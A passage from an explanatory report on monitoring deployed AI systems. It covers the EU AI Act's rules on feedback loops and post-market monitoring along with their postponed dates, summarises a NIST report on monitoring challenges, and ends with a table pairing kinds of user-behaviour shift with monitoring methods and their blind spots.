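Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act also binds companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

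Article 72 also requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 26(5) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to monitor how it operates and tell the provider about risks.

Most of these rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements in Articles 15 and 26 because technical standards were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

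It is less clear when Article 72 applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the article's duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in many regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives only the 2027 and 2028 dates for high-risk obligations in general. The amendment postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 72 itself. The duty to monitor may therefore formally apply already, even though the definition of the systems it covers is not yet in effect. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

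Even when they take full effect, these rules will cover only some of the shifts described here. Article 15(4) is about biased outputs that return as inputs, so it wouldn't cover users who become harder to please. It also may not cover a model that stays frozen between yearly releases, even though each release may be trained on data from people who adapted to the last one. An ordinary writing assistant usually wouldn't count as high-risk.

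In March 2026, the US agency NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report based on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Its list of unsolved problems includes detecting drift and capturing feedback loops between people and AI.

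The report lists problems but doesn't set standards or tell companies which methods to use. One workshop participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Human factors came up more among participants than in the published papers, which Rao and colleagues think could mean that researchers have neglected them. The report also describes a conflict between monitoring and privacy, because detailed records that would help a team understand its users can also expose those users' private information. This conflict affects most of the methods above, particularly following individuals for months.

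### Which method for which shift?

No single method covers every kind of shift, but some make up for one another's weaknesses. A team with limited resources could start with a small holdback group that includes newcomers, because it provides both a frozen model and a comparison group.

| Kind of shift | Method | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| People make harder or different requests | Run an old version in the shadows on current requests | How people would write for a version they haven't used |
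| People adapt their prompts to a new version | Staged release on random dates | Adaptation that continues after everyone has upgraded |
| People become stricter or more lenient | Frozen models and saved answers | Whether expectations or real needs have changed |
| Newcomers differ from established users | Cohort tracking | Why people left, and what newcomers learned elsewhere |
| A new version slowly changes its users | Holdback group | Influence between the two groups |
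| Users change one another | Assign whole firms or regions to a version | Influence that spreads through the whole public |
| A prediction changes the outcome | Record predictions with outcomes | Models that follow a fixed rule, and people who change their inputs |
| Rivals or outside events change behaviour | Follow the holdback group and newcomers' first sessions over time | Which outside event was responsible |
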